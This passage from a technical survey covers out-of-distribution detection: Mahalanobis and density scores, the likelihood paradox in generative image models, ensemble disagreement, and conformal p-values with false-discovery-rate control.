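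Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, ran a more thorough test. It used nine features that summarize how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, mostly in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. For each task, the score was a Mahalanobis-type distance from the mean of 200 to 250 normal texts. Saghir counted toxic, hateful, ironic and spam messages as OOD, along with attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

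Some scores appeared to work only because they tracked text length, which a developer may miss without comparing texts of similar length. One score adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only spam and normal messages of similar length. Another dropped only from 0.890 to 0.828, and Saghir's own distance score rose slightly.

Even with length matched, the distance score tended to place hateful messages closer to the training data than normal ones (AUROC 0.444). A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did carry some information about which messages were hateful. The pattern was the same for toxic conversations (0.457 for the distance score and 0.656 for the classifier) and ironic tweets (0.435 and 0.614).

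OOD inputs can be closer to the reference mean on average than normal inputs, even when their center is farther away. This is because a group's average squared distance from the reference mean equals the squared distance of its center from that mean plus the group's variance. Suppose normal messages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in a single feature, so their average squared distance is 1. If hateful messages have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6, theirs is $0.25+0.36=0.61$. Saghir found this pattern for toxic conversations and hate speech, where the OOD group had the more distant center and the smaller spread.

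Distance did work on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.82 for spam and 0.78 for attempts to get around safety rules when the features were chosen without the task's own labels. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the tests used nine summary features rather than the full representation that Lee and colleagues or Sun and colleagues would use. But the backward ranking of toxic and hateful texts persisted on most of the five models, and a nearest-neighbor distance also ranked ironic tweets backward.

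No simple correction fixed the score for every task. When Saghir gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam. Reversing the score would also help with hate speech but ruin the detection of spam. Without labelled examples of future messages, a developer cannot know which case applies.

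## Scores from estimated density and from model disagreement

Distances to stored examples estimate density only indirectly. A developer can instead fit a density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and use $s(x)=-\log p(x)$ as the score, which is higher where training inputs are rarer. Other scores measure how much the answers of several trained classifiers differ.

### When a density cutoff is the best test

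By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for OOD inputs rejects an input when the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ exceeds a cutoff. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, much as Sun and colleagues assumed for the neighbor distance, $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so the inputs with the highest ratio are those with the lowest density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that no other score has a higher AUROC under this assumption, building on an argument Christopher Bishop made in the 1990s.

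If a system accepts only the inputs inside a region that contains 95% of familiar inputs, its false alarm rate is 5%. Many regions meet this condition. The one where the density exceeds a cutoff has the smallest volume, so statisticians call it a minimum-volume set. When OOD inputs are spread evenly, the share that lands in a region is proportional to its volume, so the smallest region gives the fewest misses.

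For example, suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and OOD inputs are uniform between −10 and 10. The density rule accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, so it misses $3.92/20$, or 19.6%, of the OOD inputs. A rule that accepts everything below 1.645 has the same 5% false-alarm rate but misses 58%. If the OOD inputs are instead uniform between 0 and 10, the density rule still misses 19.6%, while the one-sided rule misses 16.5%.

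### Density depends on the coordinates

Assuming an even spread is less neutral than it sounds, because inputs that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates are unevenly spread in another. If an invertible function $f$ recodes each input as $z=f(x)$, the density changes according to the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

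Density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ compresses it. Suppose each photograph in a set has an average brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and $x$ has density $2x$ across the set. A photograph with brightness 0.5 has density 1 and one with brightness 0.9 has density 1.8, so the darker one counts as less familiar. If the software stores $x^2$ instead, the same two photographs both have density 1. If it stores $x^4$, their densities are 2 and 0.62, and the brighter one counts as less familiar.

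Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. They prove two results that hold even when the developer knows the true density exactly. First, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible recoding of a single coordinate can make the density equal to that score, so recoding can produce any ranking of the inputs. Second, in two or more dimensions, recoding can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a well-understood distribution such as a Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs are unfamiliar.

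Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely recode inputs to confuse a detector. But they point out that ordinary pixel values already reflect sensor tuning, image processing and downsampling, and that nobody chose these steps with anomaly detection in mind. Their proofs show that a density cutoff always relies on an assumption about coordinates, though that assumption may be a good one in a particular case.

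Järve and colleagues draw this more hopeful conclusion. They suspected that pixels were the wrong coordinates, so they fitted a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, to the penultimate features of a ResNet-18. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the model's density had an AUROC of 0.873 on near-OOD images, close to the 0.906 for the nearest-neighbor distance. With 200 ImageNet classes instead, its AUROC was 0.522, compared with 0.816 for the neighbor distance and 0.709 for a simple Gaussian. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. They may be right, but Li and colleagues found that describing the familiar data better can worsen detection, which suggests that more training may not be enough.

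Järve and colleagues also conjecture that some recoding always makes the OOD inputs uniform. Even if they are right, finding that recoding requires knowing where the OOD inputs are, which the developer does not know.

### The densest point can be untypical

High density at a point also does not mean that inputs near it are common. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the center, $e^{500}$ times the density at a radius of $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$. But samples practically never land near the center, because the region around it has so little volume. Their squared distance from the center averages 1,000, and about 95% of them fall at a radius between 30.2 and 33.0.

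If the center is a plain grey image, that image counts as the most familiar possible under a density cutoff, although the Gaussian would never generate anything like it. The Mahalanobis distance has the same property because it is a Gaussian log-density with the sign and constants changed. This is why text A scored zero at a class mean with no training review nearby.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example of how density can rank inputs backward when the OOD inputs are less spread out, as happened with the hateful messages. The familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Under the correct density for the familiar inputs, the average log-density is −1.42 for familiar inputs and −0.92 for OOD inputs. Zhang and Wischik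 therefore accept low density as a sign that an input is an outlier, but not as a test of which distribution it came from.

### What happened with image models

Researchers hoped that better generative models would make density a reliable safeguard against out-of-distribution inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image into Gaussian noise, so the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density the flow assigns to the image. Researchers usually call this density the likelihood and report it in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

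After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 for SVHN house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and over the 3,072 dimensions of each image the difference is about 3,300 bits. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

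The stretching term in the change-of-variables formula was higher for house numbers, but it doesn't fully explain the problem, which remained when Nalisnick and colleagues used flows in which this term is the same for every image. Their explanation was that the pixel values of house numbers have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 images but vary less, as in Zhang and Wischik's example.

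The following year, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that also rejects inputs whose density is too high. It takes a batch of $M$ inputs and compares their average negative log-density with the average $\hat H$ over the training data:

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M -\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right| .$$

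The cutoff is the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$ across many batches of size $M$ drawn at random from held-out familiar data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches when $M=2$ and all of them when $M=10$, with false alarms at about 1%. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when $M=150$. For a model trained on faces, CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, so no cutoff on likelihood could separate them. Batches are also of limited use for abstention, where the system has to decide about each input separately.

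Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attributed the problem to features that carry little meaning but contribute most of the likelihood. In pictures of clothing, for example, the likelihood depended heavily on how many pixels were black background. In bacterial genomes, it depended on the share of the bases G and C. Their remedy uses a second model with density $p_0$, trained on copies of the data in which they had replaced characters or pixel values at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This noise destroys most of the meaningful structure but leaves the background statistics. The score is

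$$s_{\mathrm{LR}}(x)=\log p_0(x)-\log p(x),$$

in which the contribution of the background roughly cancels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to about 0.93. On genomes from newly discovered bacteria, the gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. To choose the amount of noise they used other OOD examples, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images, so the method was not entirely free of OOD data.

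The background model introduces problems of its own. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that a developer must discover the relevant background statistics and then model them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds that both models must capture the background equally well. It proposes a correction that uses the number of bits a standard compression program needs for the image instead of a second model. Simple images compress well and also tend to get high likelihoods, so the correction subtracts the compressed length from the negative log-likelihood.

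Zhang and Wischik show that these corrections are all likelihood ratios with different assumptions about $p_{\text{out}}$. A plain density cutoff uses a constant, the background model uses the distribution of noisy copies of the training data, and the compression score uses a distribution in which inputs that compress better are more probable. The objection about coordinates doesn't apply to a ratio, since recoding the input multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The objection still applies to the typicality test. Le Lan and Dinh note that some recodings make the density uniform, and then every input passes the test.

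### How the corrections have held up

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested these scores again on a newer kind of flow, one image at a time, and proposed their own score, SITN. It runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then checks whether the resulting 3,072 numbers look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic measures whether the values follow that distribution, and another measures whether neighboring values are correlated. The table gives the AUROC of four scores.

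| Familiar data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Compression correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |

The older corrections do well on the pair of datasets that made the problem famous, but much less well on other pairs. The compression correction is worse than the raw likelihood when faces are the in-distribution data, and typicality is worse than guessing when faces are the OOD data. The images that typicality rated least familiar were all plain, in-distribution CIFAR-10 images with uniform backgrounds.

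SITN is much better on average but still weak at separating CIFAR-10 images from faces. It also wrongly flags familiar images with large areas of constant color, because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise. Le Lan and Dinh's second result also applies to SITN. Two flows can both map the familiar data to a perfect Gaussian, yet map the same image to different points, one typical of that Gaussian and the other not.

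Other papers have also looked for the missing information. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) analyzes the likelihood gap between familiar and OOD images in terms of entropy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier corrections for reducing a generative model to one or a few numbers, and instead compares likelihoods from many points inside the model. Because it works on batches of inputs, it has the same drawback for abstention as the original typicality test.

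### Disagreement among models

Density scores don't require class labels or depend on the classifier. Disagreement scores instead come from a deep ensemble, which is a set of classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seeds determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training pushes the classifiers to agree on the training data but doesn't force them to agree elsewhere, so disagreement may indicate an unfamiliar input.

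The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information from the earlier split of total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the estimate is

$$\hat I(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m).$$

Take two members and two classes, and measure entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

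| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The top two rows show the same contrast as the ten film-review models. The bottom row shows how the score fails. If every member of a cat-dog ensemble labels an airplane "dog" with 90% probability, disagreement is zero and the system accepts the answer. Members that share an architecture and training data may well make the same mistake.

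Ren and colleagues (2019) measured the benefit of using an ensemble, although they averaged the members' predictions instead of computing mutual information. With clothing images as the familiar data and handwritten digits as OOD, the AUROC of the highest class probability was 0.734 for one classifier, 0.839 for five and 0.857 for twenty. On bacterial genomes, it was 0.634, 0.682 and 0.695. Most of the gain comes from the first few members, while the compute needed to train and run the ensemble rises in proportion to its size.

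Ensembles have been less helpful for density. The WAIC score averages the log-likelihood over several generative models and subtracts the variance between them, so inputs on which the models disagree score lower. Using five models, Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.332 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues had already failed to reproduce the better results that WAIC's inventors reported.

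### Distance-aware single networks

Running ten networks on every input takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get a similar signal from a single network. The main obstacle is that a network can map different kinds of input to overlapping features, as the small CIFAR-10 classifier did with dogs and cats.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the network in two places. Spectral normalization restricts the weights so that no layer can change the distance between two inputs too much. In a residual network, each block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha<1$, then

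$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert (x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\rVert\le(1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Two different inputs therefore cannot end up at the same point, but this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, the final distance can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the original. The original distance is also between pixels, so preserving it is useful only for keeping features from collapsing together.

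SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty about its output grows with distance from the training features. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example and a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance $d$ is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is a length scale that the developer sets. The variance is 0.22 at $d=\ell/2$, 0.63 at $d=\ell$ and 0.98 at $d=2\ell$. Averaging over this uncertainty moves the class probabilities towards an even split, so the network becomes less confident far from its training data.

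Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, keeps the spectral normalization but leaves the last layer alone. After training, the developer fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores an input by the density of the mixture,

$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. This is close to the Mahalanobis score, except that each class has its own covariance matrix and all classes contribute. DDU treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the class probabilities as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, which it trusts only where density is high. A digit halfway between 4 and 9 should then have a high density and a high entropy, while a photograph of a face should have a low density whatever its entropy.

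Järve and colleagues caution that spectral normalization can improve detection by producing better features, so a good result with it does not show that the density estimate is good. They therefore left it out of their experiments. Without it, a Gaussian with no correlations between features had an AUROC of 0.692 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.873 for their diffusion model. DDU's density also depends on the coordinates of the feature space, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to it in full.

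### Do these scores measure epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers often treat all these scores as estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split based on mutual information as standard in OOD detection and in selective prediction, where a model may abstain. Since epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove, a simple check is to see how a score changes when the training set doubles.

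Density fails this check because it does not change as more data of the same kind is collected. If a developer collects twice as many film reviews from the same site, the estimate of $p(x)$ becomes more precise, but $p(x)$ stays the same. A review in verse is still rare, even if the model now has enough examples to label such reviews well. DDU's density behaves the same way. SNGP's variance, however, shrinks as nearby examples accumulate and stays high where there are none, which is closer to the intended meaning.

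Mutual information passes the check in theory. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with $n$ training examples it is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the mutual information. The same variance also counts for more when the true answer is nearly certain. For two classes the formula becomes the variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, so a given variance counts 2.8 times as much at $p=0.9$ as at $p=0.5$.

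A deep ensemble captures only part of this quantity. Its members differ in random seed but share one training set, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. Jain and Bates estimated both parts by randomly reweighting the training examples many times and training an ensemble on each version. In their experiments, the seeds accounted for the larger part, which helps explain why ensembles work as well as they do. In a small logistic regression, the reweighting estimate closely matched the correct mutual information, which they could compute by simulation.

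The theory assumes that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the right probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states more generally that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the assumed model is well specified. A cat-dog classifier shown an airplane violates that condition, since no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. The condition is therefore least plausible for the inputs on which abstention matters most. Even where it holds, more training data can make the score less useful for finding OOD inputs. Li and colleagues observed this in a small classifier, which got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew.

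The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a large network on a given photograph. Benchmarks usually measure how well a score separates two datasets. A high AUROC is evidence that a score is useful for that pair of datasets, but it does not show that the score measures epistemic uncertainty.

Calling all these scores epistemic uncertainty is misleading when it suggests that they share a scale. *Epistemic Deep Learning* warns that mutual information is not always directly comparable with the estimates from other methods. Even ensembles of different sizes are hard to compare, because the mutual information of $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 0.69 nats for two members and 2.30 for ten. A cutoff of 1 nat could reject some inputs with the ten-member ensemble but none with the two-member one.

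## Setting the cutoff as a quantile of calibration scores

Uncertainty scores have no common scale, so developers can set the cutoff by choosing what share of familiar inputs to accept. Research on OOD detection mostly uses 95%. Lee and colleagues, for example, compared detectors at cutoffs that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar inputs. The 95% figure is a convention, but developers need only held-out data to find the matching cutoff.

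### Rules of thumb in chemistry and mapping

Chemists use models that predict a molecule's properties from numerical descriptors, such as its weight. They call the range of molecules for which they trust a model its applicability domain. One common boundary uses leverage, a measure from linear regression of how far a molecule's descriptors lie from the average. With $p$ descriptors and $n$ training molecules,

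$$h(x)=x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x,\qquad h^*=\frac{3(p+1)}{n},$$

where $X$ has one row per training molecule and each row starts with a constant 1. The limit $h^*$ is three times the average leverage in the training data. Leverage is a Mahalanobis distance in another form, and for large $n$ the limit corresponds to a squared distance of about $3p+2$ from the overall mean. If the descriptors are Gaussian, the rule rejects 1.8% of familiar molecules when there are two descriptors but only 0.04% when there are ten. A chemist who adds descriptors therefore changes the false-alarm rate without meaning to.

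Environmental scientists have a similar problem when they train a model on field samples and use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, mention a global map of soil worms that includes predictions for central Africa, although none of the training samples came from there. They compute a dissimilarity index for each place on a map, which is the distance to the nearest training sample divided by the average distance between training samples. They measure distance in the space of the model's inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, with more weight on the inputs that matter most for its predictions.

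To choose a cutoff, they simulated 972 mapping tasks with known answers and 25 to 100 training samples each. Among the quantiles they tried, the 95th percentile of the training samples' own dissimilarity worked best. With that cutoff, the average difference between the model's error on accepted places and its cross-validation error was 0.002, where the predicted quantity ranged from 0 to 1 in their worked example. The version published in 2021 uses a different rule, which *waywiser* (2023) gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). This rule rejects 0.35% of familiar inputs if the scores are Gaussian and 4.8% if they are exponential, so its false-alarm rate also depends on how the scores are distributed.

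Because the score depends only on the nearest training sample, one odd sample can make all inputs near it look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts the training samples within the cutoff distance.

Every training sample is at distance zero from itself, so Meyer and Pebesma measured its distance only to samples in other cross-validation folds. The same precaution applies to any score. Held-out calibration data solve the problem more simply and also allow an exact guarantee.

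### From ranks to a p-value

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of the calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

which is the rank of the new score, counted from the top, divided by the number of scores including the new one. If 12 of 999 calibration reviews score at least as high as a new text, its p-value is $13/1000$, or 0.013. The system abstains when $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target for the false-alarm rate.

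Suppose the new text is another review from the same source and no two scores are equal. All 1,000 scores are then exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. With $\alpha=0.05$, the system rejects it if its rank is 50 or less, which happens with probability $50/1000$. In general, with $\ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$, meaning $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down,

$$P\big(p(X)\le\alpha\big)=\frac{\ell}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

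The corresponding cutoff $t$ is the $\ell$-th largest calibration score, here the 50th largest. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they make the system less likely to reject an input.

The added 1 in the formula matters most for small calibration sets. With 19 calibration reviews, a new review has a one in twenty chance of getting the highest score. Without the added 1, a review with the highest score would have a p-value of zero, and the system would reject it at any target. With fewer than 19 calibration reviews, no cutoff on the calibration scores can meet a 5% target, and with the formula the system rejects nothing.

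The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any score, even a random number. With a random score, the system would reject 5% of reviews and accept 95% of posts, which the guarantee allows because it does not limit misses.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the calibration inputs and new familiar inputs are exchangeable. This can fail even when all the data come from one website. If 20 people wrote the 999 calibration reviews, those reviews resemble one another more than they resemble a review by someone new, so the new person's review has a more than 5% chance of being rejected.

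The developer also has to choose the score without using the calibration data. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest stored review and the developer has stored the calibration reviews too. Every calibration score is zero, so the cutoff is zero, and the system rejects every new review that isn't an exact copy of a stored one. Trying several scores on the calibration data and keeping the one with the most convenient result causes a milder form of the same problem.

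The calibration data should also be free of OOD inputs. If 100 of the 999 calibration texts were posts and had the highest scores, the cutoff, which is the 50th largest score, would be near the middle of the posts' scores. The system would then accept about half of later posts.

The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model or a good score. The same rank argument underlies conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible labels. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the conformal guarantee holds even when the model fits very badly and the sample is small.

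### One calibration set instead of the average

The 5% is an average over both the new input and the calibration set. A developer usually has one calibration set and keeps the cutoff for months. If the calibration reviews happened to be more ordinary than most, the cutoff is too low and the system will reject too many reviews for as long as that cutoff is in use. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls average guarantees weak for this reason.

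The size of this effect follows a known distribution. The true false-alarm rate is the probability that a familiar input scores above $t$. For continuous scores, the probabilities of scoring above each of the $n$ calibration scores behave like $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rate at the cutoff is the $\ell$-th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, whatever the score. For a 5% target:

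| Calibration inputs | Cutoff | True false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that it exceeds 6% | Chance that it exceeds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th largest score | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 28% | 9% |
| 999 | 50th largest score | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 8% | about 0.01% |

The relative error depends mainly on how many calibration scores lie at or above the cutoff. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) puts it at roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so stricter targets need more data. With 1,600 calibration inputs, a target of 10% is very unlikely to result in a true rate above 12%, but a target of 1% can easily result in one above 1.5%.

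The number of false alarms also depends on which test inputs happen to arrive. With 999 calibration reviews, the next 1,000 reviews produce an average of 50 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. Half of the variance comes from the calibration set and half from the test reviews.

A developer who wants more certainty that the true false-alarm rate is below 5% can use a higher cutoff. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cutoff at which this rate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 5% under the Beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs, this means using the 41st largest score instead of the 50th, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 4.1%. With 99 inputs, it means using the second largest instead of the fifth, which lowers the average to 2%. The higher cutoff also makes the system accept more OOD inputs.

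### P-values that hold for every cutoff at once

That correction works for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues wanted p-values that a developer could use with any target, or with several, after seeing the calibration data. They require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set $\mathcal D$,

$$P\big(\tilde p(X)\le t\mid \mathcal D\big)\le t\quad\text{for all } t\in(0,1),$$

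where $\tilde p$ is the corrected p-value and $X$ is a familiar input. With $\delta=0.1$, nine in ten developers get a calibration set for which every cutoff keeps its promise.

The correction starts from $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. Bates and colleagues find limits $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the sorted numbers are below their respective limits. They then replace the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. Many sets of limits meet this condition, and they chose limits that are tight for small p-values because only small p-values lead to rejection. One version uses a generalization of the Simes inequality, a classical result about sorted p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. A cruder classical bound adds the same amount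 to every p-value and would raise the smallest one to about 0.04.

For a single input, the Simes version lowers the effective false-alarm rate by at least a quarter. A developer who aims for 5% gets at most about 3.75%, even with unlimited calibration data. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend another version, tuned by simulation, that keeps the small corrections at the bottom of the range and comes close to the full 5% as the calibration set grows.

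The same limits apply directly to raw scores. A developer can plot an upper bound on the false-alarm rate against every possible cutoff, then use the plot to choose one.

### Many inputs at once

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is 5%. If 990 reviews and 10 posts arrive, the system will reject about 50 reviews and at most 10 posts, so at least five in six rejected texts are reviews. If a person must examine each rejected text, the developer may prefer to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of familiar inputs among those the system rejects.

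Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for this in 1995. It sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m},$$

and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Take ten texts with p-values of 0.004, 0.021, 0.027 and seven values of 0.19 or more, and let $\alpha$ be 10%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The second p-value is above its limit but the third is below, so the procedure rejects all three texts.

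The cutoff therefore depends on the batch. If the text with p-value 0.027 had arrived with nine ordinary reviews whose p-values were all higher, the procedure would have accepted it. The method suits screening a day's texts overnight, but is awkward for a system that has to answer each text as it arrives.

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new text gets a smaller p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues calculated that the correlation between the p-values of any two familiar inputs is $1/(n+2)$.

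This dependence does not harm the procedure. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the FDR stays within its limit if the p-values have a particular form of positive dependence, roughly meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this property when the familiar test inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. The FDR is then at most $\alpha$ times the share of familiar inputs in the batch. They also proved that the FDR stays below $\alpha$ under a common refinement, which estimates that share from the data to reject more. This was less expected because the refinement can fail with other positively dependent p-values.

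This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected p-values on standard outlier datasets, using the refined procedure with a target FDR of 20%. Each test set contained 90% familiar inputs and 10% outliers. Power is the share of outliers the procedure finds.

| Dataset | FDR at the 90th percentile, ordinary | FDR at the 90th percentile, corrected | Average power, ordinary | Average power, corrected |
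|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

With ordinary p-values, one developer in ten would have an FDR above the figure in the first column, though that figure is only modestly above 20%. The correction removes nearly all of this excess. It loses almost no detections where outliers are easy to find, but it loses more than three quarters of them on the digits. A developer with a weak score may reasonably prefer the ordinary p-values and accept some risk of a bad calibration set.

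### When the calibration set is too small to find anything

With $n$ calibration inputs, a conformal p-value can never be below $1/(n+1)$, however strange the test input. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Beyond Validity* how this affects the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 test inputs and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is $1/1001$. The procedure compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.1k/1000$, which exceeds $1/1001$ only if $k$ is at least 10. It therefore rejects either no inputs or at least ten.

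If the score separates outliers perfectly and the batch contains ten, the procedure finds all ten. If the batch contains five, the procedure finds them only when several familiar inputs also happen to have tiny p-values, so its power is 3.1%. Finding five outliers from their own p-values alone would require at least 1,999 calibration inputs, and finding a single outlier would require at least 9,999. The stronger p-values make this worse because their minimum is 0.0046, so at least 46 inputs must pass together.

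A developer can check this condition before collecting any test data, but meeting it doesn't guarantee strong detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach found weak detection on some of eight benchmark datasets even where the calibration set was large enough. They also show that scores with the same AUROC can differ in power by tens of percentage points, because the procedure uses only the extreme end of the scores for familiar inputs.

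### Why Fisher's combined test fails

Sometimes the question is whether a batch contains any OOD inputs at all, as in Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test. Ronald Fisher's classical method combines the p-values of the whole batch into

$$F=-2\sum_{j=1}^m\log p_j .$$

If all the inputs are familiar and the p-values are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom and mean $2m$. The test raises an alarm when $F$ exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

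The correlation of $1/(n+2)$ looks too small to matter, but the sum contains about $m^2$ pairs of p-values. Bates and colleagues show that their combined effect multiplies the variance of $F$ by about $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma=m/n$ is the number of test inputs per calibration input. For large samples, the false-alarm rate becomes

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

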